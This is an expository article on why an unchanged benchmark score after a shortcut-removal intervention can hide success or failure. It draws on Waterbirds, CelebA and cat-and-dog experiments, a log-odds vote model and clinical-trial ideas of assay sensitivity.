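# Reading unchanged benchmark scores after a safety intervention

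## What does an unchanged score leave undecided?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that developers use to compare machine-learning models and to check repairs. Suppose a model has learned an unwanted behaviour, such as recognising animals from the scenery or giving out instructions for making weapons. An intervention is a change to the training data, the training procedure or the model's weights that is meant to remove that behaviour. Afterwards, the developer reruns the main benchmark to see how the intervention affected everything else. The score is often within a few tenths of a point of its earlier value, which may be good news, but an intervention that did nothing would have produced the same score.

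The standard laboratory case is a classifier that sorts waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset for it called Waterbirds by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while in the test images each kind of bird appears equally often on both. A model trained normally on these images learns about the backgrounds as well as the birds, and it does badly on a duck in front of a bamboo forest.

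In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tried several fixes on this classifier. PEEL retrains the model on images with randomly swapped backgrounds. In certified shortcut immunization (CSI), a second network proposes image edits and an automatic checker accepts or rejects them. The table compares both with standard training, which minimises the average loss over the data.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst of the four bird-and-background groups | Predictions that change when only the background changes |
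|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.0% | 74.1% | 13.1% |
| PEEL | 97.9% | 94.0% | 1.5% |
| CSI | 98.0% | 74.2% | 13.9% |

PEEL removed most of the classifier's dependence on the background, while CSI removed none of it. Someone who saw only the first column could not tell them apart, and might even prefer CSI because its result there is a tenth of a point better.

The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. The bird is the core feature, which defines the task and stays predictive when conditions change. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test items from the same distribution as the training data. Alavi's average is an in-distribution accuracy because it weights each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set. The headline score is the aggregate number people usually report, such as average accuracy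 for a classifier or a general capability benchmark for a language model. A target measure measures what the developer set out to change. The last column of the table is a target measure, and the middle column, worst-group accuracy, often serves as one too.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy example to explain why in-distribution accuracy cannot replace the target measure. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could solve this task using shape, the number of white pixels, or location. All three rules pass a test with the same layout, so that test cannot show which rule the network uses. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. If the shape and location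 rules earn equal scores, a repair meant to replace one with the other therefore leaves the score unchanged whether it succeeds or fails.

### Two claims on one number

People use an unchanged score to support two different claims. One is that the intervention worked, and the other is that it did no damage elsewhere.

An unchanged headline score is evidence that the intervention did not reduce the abilities the benchmark covers, to the precision the benchmark's size allows. It is at most indirect evidence that the intervention works. An intervention that does nothing will pass any test for loss of ability, as CSI did with the bird classifier. A finding of no loss is therefore useful only after someone has shown that the intervention had an effect.

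In an early experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, the same method left average accuracy almost unchanged on two datasets but improved worst-group accuracy on only one. The method, group DRO, trains a model to minimise the loss on its worst group instead of the average loss. With default settings on Waterbirds, average test accuracy was 97.4%, against 97.3% for standard training, while worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to classify hair colour and the shortcut is gender, average accuracy was 94.7%, against 94.8% for standard training, and worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues attribute the method's weakness under default settings to the networks fitting every group in the training data almost perfectly, which left very little worst-group loss to reduce.

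### What can lie behind a flat score

An unchanged score can mean that the intervention removed its target without lowering the score, which is the result people hope for, or that it did nothing. PEEL on Waterbirds comes close to the first. CSI is an example of the second, and its average score did not change. Alavi found that CSI's second network painted over the birds themselves and that the checker accepted 79–92% of those bad edits. With a perfect checker, the method found almost nothing to train on.

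Gains and losses can also cancel, as they nearly did in PEEL's own result. The fix can fairly be called "free" on average, but not for every group. The model did slightly worse on birds in their usual places, falling from 99.7% to 99.1% for landbirds on land and from 95.9% to 94.0% for waterbirds on water. It did much better on birds out of place, rising from 86.0% to 98.9% for landbirds on water and from 74.1% to 94.4% for waterbirds on land. Because birds in their usual places carry 95% of the weight, their small losses lowered the average by about 0.86 points, while the larger gains on the other birds raised it by about 0.73. The difference is the drop of a tenth of a point in the table.

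Removing one shortcut may let another take over. In a simplified linear model that Alavi analyses, each cue adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence, equal to the log-odds that it agrees with the label. If a core feature is right 80% of the time and three shortcuts are right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time, their weights are about 1.39, 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. On an image where only the 88% shortcut points the wrong way, the total is 1.39 + 2.94 + 0.41 − 1.99, or about 2.7, and the model gets it right. Without the 95% shortcut, the total falls to about −0.2 and the model gets it wrong, because it has lost the cue that outweighed the 88% shortcut, whose own weight is unchanged.

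Alavi saw the same pattern in trained networks on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. Retraining with extra weight on the first model's mistakes shrank the accuracy gap on images with a misleading background from 8.3 points to 1.2, but widened the gap on images with a misleading object from 10.1 points to 16.4. In-distribution accuracy fell from 98.5% to 92.2% in that run, so the headline score did provide some warning. The score may not always drop, because two cues that each agree with the label 95% of the time can largely substitute for one another on in-distribution data.

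A related possibility is that the intervention suppresses a behaviour only in the cases someone tests. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in images that carried eight artificial cues, and randomised four of them. Accuracy then fell by 42 points on images where only the other four cues were misleading. A developer who checked only the four treated cues would not have seen this drop. The equivalent would be a language model that refuses harmful requests in the phrasings its developer tests but complies with them in other phrasings, while its general benchmark score stays flat.

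The remaining explanations are faults of the benchmark. It may be saturated, with scores too near the maximum to show a gain. It may be too small to distinguish a real change of a point or two from sampling noise. Or it may contain few or no items on which the behaviour makes a difference. Waterbirds has this last fault when researchers report the training-weighted average, because only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. If Alavi's standard model had classified every such bird correctly, with nothing else changed, its average would have risen by about 0.8 of a point.

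Plain test accuracy is a somewhat better measure, because half the test birds appear against a mismatched background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports this measure. Standard training gave 93.6% accuracy overall and 74.9% on the worst group. Refitting only the model's last layer on group-balanced data gave 94.3% and 90.7%, so worst-group accuracy rose by nearly 16 points while overall accuracy rose by 0.7. CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across backgrounds, gave 93.6% and 78.4%. That is a 3.5-point gain on the worst group with no change overall, but the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across runs was 3.3 points for standard training and 4.2 for CORAL, so it is hard to say whether CORAL had any effect.

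### How far a flat score should move anyone's opinion

With so many explanations on offer, it helps to put numbers on the matter. Simplify to two possibilities, that the intervention worked or that it did nothing. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after seeing the score = odds before × P(flat | worked) / P(flat | did nothing).

Suppose a developer gives an intervention a 50% chance of having worked. The developer expects removal not to hurt performance, so a successful intervention would leave the score unchanged 90% of the time. An intervention that did nothing would leave it unchanged 95% of the time, and retraining noise would change it the other 5%. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, so an unchanged score gives the developer almost no information about whether the intervention worked. The probability that it did falls from 50% to about 49%, or from 80% to 79% for someone who started more confident.

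An unchanged score can, however, be strong evidence of failure if success should have lowered it. In an earlier version of the cat-and-dog experiment, with four artificial cues, Alavi's standard model scored 99.2% on in-distribution images, while the animals alone supported only about 73%. A developer who claimed to have removed all four cues and still reported 99% would need to explain why the score had not fallen. If P(flat | worked) is 0.10 in a case like this, the ratio becomes 0.10/0.95 and the chance of success drops from 50% to about 10%.

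If a target measure improves in 90% of successful interventions and 5% of failed ones, an improvement multiplies the odds of success by 18. This raises the earlier 49% chance of success to about 94%, while no improvement lowers it to about 9%. Starting from 10%, an improvement raises the chance to only about 65%, which seems right because the developer still has to explain why the headline score didn't drop.

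These probabilities are illustrative, and multiplying the ratios assumes that the two measurements do not go wrong for the same reason. P(flat | worked) affects the result most, and it depends on how much of the original score came from the shortcut. It helps if the developer writes down an estimate of this probability before the run, because afterwards it is very easy to believe that one expected a flat score all along.

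### Assay sensitivity

Drug regulators have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. The main text is the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of ICH E10, a guideline that regulators from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on in 2000. It defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a company tests a new drug against an established one and the two groups of patients do equally well, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have worked in those patients under those conditions. A trial demonstrates its own assay sensitivity only if it finds a difference.

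The second possibility does occur in practice. Turner and Tramèr, in *Is It Always Unethical to Use a Placebo in a Clinical Trial?*, point out that drugs with an established record often fail to beat placebo in a particular trial. This happened in a well-known trial of the herbal remedy St John's wort for major depression. Its designers included a group on sertraline, a standard antidepressant, to measure the trial's sensitivity, as Duke Health explained. *Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's wort) in major depressive disorder* reports full response in 23.9% of patients on St John's wort, 24.8% of those on sertraline and 31.9% of those on placebo. Without the placebo group, someone could have claimed that the herb was as good as the drug. Sertraline did beat placebo on a secondary scale, and the investigators acknowledged that low assay sensitivity might explain their result, though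 they also noted that there was no trend at all in the herb's favour.

ICH E10 recommends this three-arm design, with a placebo and a treatment of known effect alongside the one on trial. Alavi's table happens to have the same three arms. Standard training is the untreated arm, CSI is the treatment on trial, and PEEL can serve as the treatment of known effect, since the last column shows its effect on background reliance. PEEL is indistinguishable from standard training on average accuracy, so average accuracy has no assay sensitivity for background reliance, and CSI's flat result on it is uninformative. PEEL differs greatly from standard training in the share of predictions that change with the background, so CSI's failure to change that share is informative.

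The guideline also covers the claim that the intervention did not harm the model's performance. To show that a drug does not cause some adverse event, investigators must know that they would have seen the event if the drug had caused it. The FDA text says that such a study should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause the event. For a model, this would mean damaging a copy by a known amount and checking that the benchmark score drops. Inferring that there was no harm because no significant drop was found has a poor history in medicine. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* cites a review of 88 papers that claimed two treatments were equivalent. In 67% of them, the claim rested only on the failure to find a significant difference, and only 23% had set a margin and run an appropriate test against it.

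Most kinds of carelessness make two groups look more alike, so an investigator who hopes to find no difference has less incentive to be careful than one who hopes to find a difference. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, say that trials meant to find no difference "tend to reward the careless". They imagine a randomisation so badly botched that each group ends up with half its patients on the new drug and half on the old. Such a trial would very probably appear to show that the new drug is no worse. Similarly, a developer who loads the untreated model twice by mistake gets an unchanged benchmark score. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) makes this asymmetry a central concern, because poor assay sensitivity raises the risk of falsely finding similarity but not of falsely finding superiority.

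The analogy with drug trials is imperfect. The main outcome in a drug trial is usually what the drug is supposed to change, while a headline benchmark score is usually closer to a check for side effects, so an unchanged score may be what a successful intervention should produce. Evaluators therefore have to establish assay sensitivity twice, once for the measure of the intended change and once for the measure of side effects. A trial against an established drug can also show no difference because both drugs worked, but a before-and-after test compares a model with its untreated version, so an unchanged score is more like a drug failing to beat placebo. Finally, drug trials can draw on earlier trials with the same comparator, whereas a benchmark that reliably detected damage in last year's models may not do so in this year's, particularly if scores have risen close to the maximum.

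Model developers can run controlled comparisons much more easily than medical researchers, because they can treat one copy of a model and leave another alone without denying any patient medicine. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) is a benchmark of whether language models can report changes to their own internal computation. It used a model trained to report such changes as a positive control, and the test detected a strong signal from it. It also included sham changes, the equivalent of a placebo. None of the eight models then examined did better than the sham. That result is hard to attribute to a test that cannot detect anything, although the positive control validated the test only for the kind of change the trained model had learned to report. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a randomised study of programs that language models write from scientific theories,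 reports a null result after excluding two technical artefacts. It also reports that the study had no positive control, so there is no measure of how small an effect it could have found.

A test can have working positive controls and still be too small to detect the effect being studied. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of how well models of emotion in audio generalise, looked for a physiological effect in individual listeners and found none, although its positive controls worked. The researchers later calculated the statistical power of 30 trials per person and found that the individual-level analysis could not have detected an effect of any plausible size.

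## When should removing a shortcut lower in-distribution accuracy?

A developer can estimate in advance how likely a successful removal is to leave the score unchanged by comparing what a model can score using the core feature alone with what it scores when it also uses the shortcut. Alavi's simplified linear model reduces this comparison to arithmetic.

### Cues as weighted votes

The model has two equally common labels. A core feature indicates the right label with probability p, and each shortcut does so with its own probability ρ. The cues' errors are independent, so a misleading background is no more common on images where the bird is hard to recognise.

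Under these assumptions, the best classifier uses the log-odds vote from the earlier three-shortcut example, weighting the core by log(p/(1 − p)) and each shortcut by log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). A cue that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right half the time gets 0. Alavi proves that logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly these weights, and that randomising a shortcut in the training data reduces its weight to zero without changing the others. Models fitted to 100,000 training points departed from this rule in only 0.39% of 7,680 checks, all in cases where the vote was nearly tied.

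If the core is perfect (p = 1), it predicts every label correctly and the shortcut adds no information. If p is below 1, the core indicates the wrong label for some images, and the shortcut usually indicates the right one. A classifier that ignores the shortcut misclassifies those images. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy on a fixed distribution rewards sensitivity to every predictive correlation, stable or not, so methods that discourage shortcuts often lower it.

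### One shortcut, three outcomes

With a single shortcut, removal can have three quite different effects on the average. The table gives accuracy before and after a complete removal.

| Situation | Average, in-distribution | Images where the shortcut agrees with the label | Images where the shortcut is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core 90%, shortcut 95% | 95% → 90% | 100% → 90% | 0% → 90% |
| Core 90%, shortcut 85% | 90% → 90% | 90% → 90% | 90% → 90% |
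| Perfect core, stronger shortcut, max-margin training | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 100% |

When the shortcut is right 95% of the time and the core 90%, the classifier gives the shortcut more weight and follows it whenever the two disagree. They disagree on 14% of images, with the shortcut right on 9.5% and the core on 4.5%. Following the shortcut therefore gives higher accuracy on images like the training images, and removing it lowers accuracy by five points. In general, if the shortcut's accuracy ρ is larger than the core's accuracy p, removing the shortcut lowers accuracy by ρ − p. If accuracy is still 95% after the treatment, the developer should be concerned, because the classifier is probably still using the shortcut or has replaced it with another cue.

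*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports losses of this kind in text classification. It tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on three datasets with three kinds of shortcut each. IRM trains a model to use features whose relation to the label stays the same across several training environments. In all nine combinations, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than standard training in-distribution and 6.9 to 58.1 points higher once the shortcut was inverted. The paper attributes the losses to discarding features that were still predictive. Some of the loss could also come from IRM being harder to train, and the accuracy figures alone cannot separate the two causes.

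When the shortcut is right only 85% of the time, its weight is 1.73 against the core's 2.20, so the core already determines every answer. Removing the shortcut therefore changes only the classifier's confidence. Before removal, the classifier assigns its answer a 98% probability of being right when the cues agree and 61% when they disagree. Afterwards, it assigns 90% every time. Unchanged accuracy can't show whether the removal worked, because accuracy would be the same either way. But the average cross-entropy loss, which penalises misplaced confidence, rises from 0.22 to 0.33 when the shortcut is removed. There was also less to fix in this case, because the classifier was already right on 90% of the reversed images.

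Removing a shortcut is no longer harmless when there is a second, independent shortcut that is also right 85% of the time. Together the two shortcuts outweigh the core, so the classifier follows the majority of the three cues and scores 95.2%. Removing one shortcut lowers accuracy to 90%, and then removing the other doesn't change it, even though the two are equally strong.

Unequal class sizes have a similar effect. Alavi shows that the rarer class starts with a handicap equal to the log-odds of its share, which is 1.32 if 21% of the images are waterbirds. With the 90% core and a single 85% shortcut, the classifier then predicts "waterbird" only if both cues indicate it, so it misclassifies every waterbird whose shortcut is reversed. Removing the shortcut raises accuracy on those waterbirds to 90% but lowers average accuracy from 93.9% to 90%. A developer who compared only the reliability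 of the two cues would have expected no change.

In the last row of the table, the core is always right and the shortcut is right on every training image. Their log-odds are infinite, so they can't determine the weights. Gradient descent on the usual classification loss instead approaches the max-margin solution. The margin is the amount by which a classifier's output favours the right label, and the max-margin solution reaches a set margin on every training example with the smallest possible weights. Since both features are perfectly reliable in training, their weights depend on how large each feature is in the input.

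Suppose the core feature enters the input as plus or minus 1 and the shortcut as plus or minus 2. The classifier's weights are 0.2 for the core and 0.4 for the shortcut, which gives each training example a margin of 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. Using the core alone would take a weight of 1, raising the sum of squared weights from 0.2 to 1. If the shortcut reverses, the margin becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the classifier is wrong every time. Randomising the shortcut during training moves all the weight to the core, and accuracy on reversed examples rises from 0% to 100%. In-distribution accuracy is 100% before and after because the in-distribution test contains no reversed examples. It would also have been 100% if the removal had failed, so here the developer should ignore the headline score and test on reversed examples.

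### Why networks use shortcuts they do not need

Assuming that the training data contains no counterexamples is a strong assumption, since real training sets usually contain some. In Alavi's model, one genuine example with the shortcut reversed is enough to make the max-margin solution give the core some weight where it would otherwise have given it none. The core is also often perfect in principle, since the bird does determine whether a picture shows a waterbird. Even so, standard training often fails to find the core. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows why.

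The synthetic data had one feature that always equaled the label, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and 298 noise features. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy, with a training loss of around one billionth. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the model scored below 40%, worse than random guessing. It was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not.

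The preference for small weights again explains this. Because the shortcut is large, a small weight on it produces a comfortable margin for the 900 or so training examples it classifies correctly. The model can memorise the other 100 or so by putting weight on the random noise features unique to each example. With d input features, this raises the margins of the memorised examples roughly in proportion to d, but disturbs the other examples only in proportion to the square root of d. Puli and colleagues prove that if the exceptions are few enough, the input has enough features and the shortcut is large enough, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature. They also prove that this can happen with fewer parameters than training examples, so having too many parameters is not the whole explanation.

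*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a similar sequence during training. Once the model confidently fits the majority of examples using the shortcut, the loss on them flattens and little gradient remains for learning the core features. The model then overfits the remaining minority. Puli and colleagues argue that an earlier theory of this gradient shortage relies on an assumption that fails in their linear task, although the theory's remedy works there. The two accounts may be right about different networks.

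Their result also shows that successfully removing a shortcut can raise the in-distribution score, a case the three-row table omits. The accuracies for the two groups imply that the model would get about 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% on fresh data from its own training distribution. Puli and colleagues then trained with losses that stop rewarding a margin once it passes a threshold, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. They prove that, in the linear task with fewer features than examples, a classifier with equal margins on all examples must use only the perfect feature. One such loss brought test accuracy close to 100% even with the shortcut reversed, so in-distribution accuracy would have risen by about 16 points. If memorised exceptions are limiting a model's accuracy, an unchanged score after treatment is therefore mildly disappointing.

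### A cost without any lost information

So far, removing a shortcut has lowered average accuracy only when the shortcut carried information that the core features lacked. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that accuracy can also fall when the shortcut adds no information. In its setting, the shortcut is an exact function of the core features, and removing it leaves those features intact. Removal can still hurt accuracy when there is too little training data to determine the model.

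The paper's smallest example is a regression with two core features, z₁ and z₂. The true target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the shortcut is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. There is one training example, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Because z₂ = 0, this example gives no information about how z₂ affects y. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly, and the training method picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

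Without the shortcut, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, so its squared weights sum to 4. With the shortcut, it can fit equally well with a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, and the squared weights sum to only 2. Since s is z₁ + αz₂, this second model predicts 2z₁ + αz₂, which gives z₂ a weight of α even though z₂ never varied in training. The true weight on z₂ is 2, so the model with the shortcut is more accurate for any α between 0 and 4. For example, removing the shortcut lowers accuracy at α = 2, where the model with the shortcut predicts perfectly, and raises it at α = −2.

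In general, removing the shortcut raises the error if the shortcut and the target are related in the same direction in the parts of the input that the training data covered and the parts it did not, provided the relation is strong enough compared with the weight the model gave the shortcut. This condition depends on the core features in both training and test data, so removal may increase the error even in two cases often assumed to be safe: when the shortcut and the target depend on entirely separate core features, and when the dataset is balanced so that the two are statistically independent.

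Khani and Liang then trained classifiers on small labelled sets, 1,000 examples for celebrity photographs and 500 for online comments. In the CelebA photographs the task was to tell whether a person was wearing lipstick, and the shortcut was a separate input recording whether the person wore earrings. Withholding that input had these effects:

| Group | Share of people | With the earrings input | Without it |
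|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

The average fell by one point, which many developers would call flat, but one group gained almost 26 points and another lost 11. The accuracy of the model with the earrings input dropped to 66.7% when that input was set to the worse value for each photograph. The other model had no such input, so its accuracy stayed at 82.5%.

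For the comments, the task was to detect toxicity and the shortcuts were 17 identity terms such as "gay" and "Chinese". Replacing these terms with a neutral token lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. The gap between the identity terms with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 70.1 points to 28.4 among toxic comments, and from 20.5 to 1.8 among non-toxic ones. Accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments containing "gay" and rose by 19 on non-toxic ones. This is a less clear example of accuracy falling without a loss of useful information, because Khani and Liang found some comments whose toxicity really depends on which group they mention, and some that annotators had labelled with a bias against the group. An identity term helps predict these labels, so part of the fall in average accuracy was unavoidable.

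The accuracy lost to scarce data should shrink as the training set grows. Khani and Liang tested this in a third experiment, where models had to name the left of two side-by-side handwritten digits and the right digit matched it 90% of the time. The accuracy gap between the models with and without the shortcut narrowed as Khani and Liang added training examples. For a developer with a large training set, this source of loss probably matters less than an imperfect core.

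Training with unlabelled data can recover some of the lost accuracy. In the self-training method that Khani and Liang tested, the model with the shortcut first labels a large unlabelled set. A second model, which never receives the shortcut, then learns from both the original labels and the new ones. They prove that in the linear setting, with enough unlabelled examples, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first. On CelebA, the second model scored 83.2%, close to the original 83.5%, and kept 58.7% on people with earrings only. On the comments, it reached 89.6%, recovering about half the loss. If shortcut removal with self-training succeeds, the benchmark score should therefore stay nearly unchanged.

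Self-training also copies errors. In the regression example with α = −2, the second model would learn the wrong weight of −2 on z₂ from the first model's labels. Something similar seems to have happened with the digits. On mismatched pairs, the original model scored 53.4%, the model without the shortcut 64.1% and the self-trained model 56.7%. Self-training returned the average to its original 92.7% but lost most of the gain on mismatched pairs.

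### Four shortcuts on cats and dogs

Alavi's cat-and-dog experiment is a good test of the arithmetic because the researcher controls every cue. The training set has 4,000 cats and 4,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Each image carries a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, and each cue agrees with the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained networks from scratch with every subset of the four cues randomised, and tested them on all 16 combinations of agreeing and reversed cues.

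To a person, the animal settles the label, but the p that matters for predicting the network's score is the 73% or so that it can reach from the animals alone. With p = 0.73 and four cues at 0.95, the weighted vote gives these expectations:

| Cues removed | Average accuracy expected from the vote | Average accuracy observed | Worst-group accuracy, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
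| One | 99.3% | 97.6–99.5% | 0.1% |
| Two | 97.2% | 95.2–96.4% | 0.7% |
| Three | 95.0% | 84.5–96.1% | 6.3% |
| All four | 73% | 73.0% | 70.9% |

The final match is weak support for the theory, since the core's 73% is hard to distinguish from the treated network's own score. The rows above it are a better test because the animal contributes little to those predictions. They agree with the observations to within about two points, except when only the tint remained. In that case, average accuracy was 84.5% and worst-group accuracy was 22.1%. A classifier that followed only the tint would have scored 95%, so the network evidently did not fully use this faint cue.

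Nearly all of the drop in accuracy comes from removing the last cue. A developer could remove three of the four shortcuts, usually see the score fall by only three or four points, and still have a model that fails almost completely when the remaining cue is reversed. Removing that cue lowers the score by another 22 points in most cases. At this step, the groups in which only already-removed cues were reversed lost 24.5 points on average. The simplest form of the theory predicts no change for these groups because it covers only images where the core is right. The loss came from images where the network misread the animal but the remaining cue had still led it to the correct answer.

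Randomising the cues in only half of the training images gave intermediate results, with average accuracy of 85.7% and worst-group accuracy of 40.3%. Alavi then corrupted some of these edits by replacing the animal with one of the other class while keeping the old label. As the share of corrupted edits rose to 30%, the network went back to relying on the shortcuts. Average accuracy rose to 98.0%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 49.8% in that set of runs to 1.2%.

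A fall in the score is not proof of success either, as the other treatments Alavi tried on the same images show.

| Treatment | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Extra weight on the first model's mistakes | 98.6% | 0.2% |
| CSI | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| Last layer refitted on images with randomised cues | 63.6% | 43.6% |
| Group DRO | 60.1% | 34.4% |
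| PEEL without its audit of the edits | 63.3% | 60.8% |
| PEEL | 73.4% | 71.3% |

Both treatments that left the average almost unchanged failed. Refitting the last layer and group DRO lowered the average by more than 35 points and fixed only part of the problem. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy also varied from 0.8% to 50.1% between runs. PEEL's audit checks a sample of the edits and rejects types that alter the animal. Without the audit, such edits entered the training data, and average accuracy was ten points lower than necessary. A score well below 73% suggests that the treatment has damaged the network's use of the core.

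The same kind of intervention can barely change the score when the core is strong. Alavi used a bird dataset with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, and started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Removing both shortcuts lowered average accuracy from 98.9% to 98.5% and raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%.

Much of the difference seems to come from features the networks had already learned. When Alavi retrained only the last layer with the shortcuts randomised, worst-group accuracy reached 95.7% on the birds but 19.0% on the cats and dogs. The bird network was pretrained and could already represent birds well, whereas the cat-and-dog network was trained from scratch and had learned the artificial cues but almost nothing about the animals. To predict the score, a developer should therefore estimate p with the same architecture,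 starting weights and amount of data as the real model, rather than from human accuracy on the task. One way is to train a copy on images that never contained the shortcut.

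## What happened to average accuracy when shortcuts were removed on standard benchmarks?

Most of the published evidence on removing shortcuts comes from four datasets, two of images and two of text. Researchers usually report average and worst-group accuracy with and without a repair, so readers can see how often the average stays about the same when a repair works.

### The four benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues set up three of the four benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The training set contains only 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water.

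CelebA needed no editing, because about 94% of the blond people in its training portraits are women. In MultiNLI, a model must classify whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the contradictions often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". As a result, about three-quarters of the training pairs with one of these words in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs.

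The fourth dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity. Eight identities and two labels give 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Training examples | Worst group under standard training, with its share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
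| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | Waterbirds on land, 1.2% |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | Blond men, 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | Entailed, neutral or contradicted | Negation word | 206,175 | Neutral pairs with a negation word, 1.0% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of an identity | About 269,000 | Toxic comments mentioning Christians, 0.9% |

The worst group makes up about 1% of the training data in every case, so raising its accuracy from 50% to 90% adds only about 0.4 points to in-distribution accuracy.

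CivilComments is the least clear test of a shortcut. A model that mainly treated identity terms as signs of toxicity should do worst on harmless comments that mention an identity. The standard model in *Just Train Twice* did worse on toxic comments, getting 57–75% of them right, depending on the identity mentioned, compared with 75–96% of non-toxic ones. Much of the problem seems to be that it misses toxic comments, which are the rarer class. Balancing the two labels without using identity information gave about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO. A better worst-group score on this dataset may therefore have little to do with removing a shortcut.

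### Three repairs

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. It keeps a weight for each group, increases the weight of groups with high loss, and scales each training update by the weight of the example's group. Sagawa and colleagues found that strong regularisation or early stopping prevents the failure described earlier, which occurs under default settings.

Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains a standard model briefly and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data in which each of those examples appears 100 times for Waterbirds or 50 times for CelebA. The method needs no group labels for training, but its developers used them on a smaller validation set to choose the settings. On Waterbirds, the mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, although these made up only 19.1% of all the mistakes collected.

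*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method mentioned earlier that refits only a trained network's last layer on group-balanced data. DFR therefore depends on the features the network has already learned.

### The scores

Four recent papers tabulate these methods alongside new ones: Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*; Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*; Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*; and Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy,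 in per cent.

| Dataset | Reported by | Standard | Group DRO | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 97.0 / 63.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 | – | – |
| | *Just Train Twice*, 2021 | 97.3 / 72.6 | – | 93.3 / 86.7 | – |
| | Jo and colleagues, 2025 | 97.3 / 62.6 | 92.7 / 90.6 | 89.3 / 83.8 | 97.0 / 90.2 |
| | Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 90.7 / 64.9 | 93.2 / 87.2 | 89.5 / 86.4 | 93.6 / 89.7 |
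| | Park and colleagues, 2025 | 84.1 / 69.1 | 88.8 / 78.6 | – | – |
| | Garg and colleagues, 2026 | 97.3 / 63.3 | 92.7 / 90.7 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 96.7 / 92.1 |
| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 88.9 | – | – |
| | *Just Train Twice*, 2021 | 95.6 / 47.2 | – | 88.0 / 81.1 | – |
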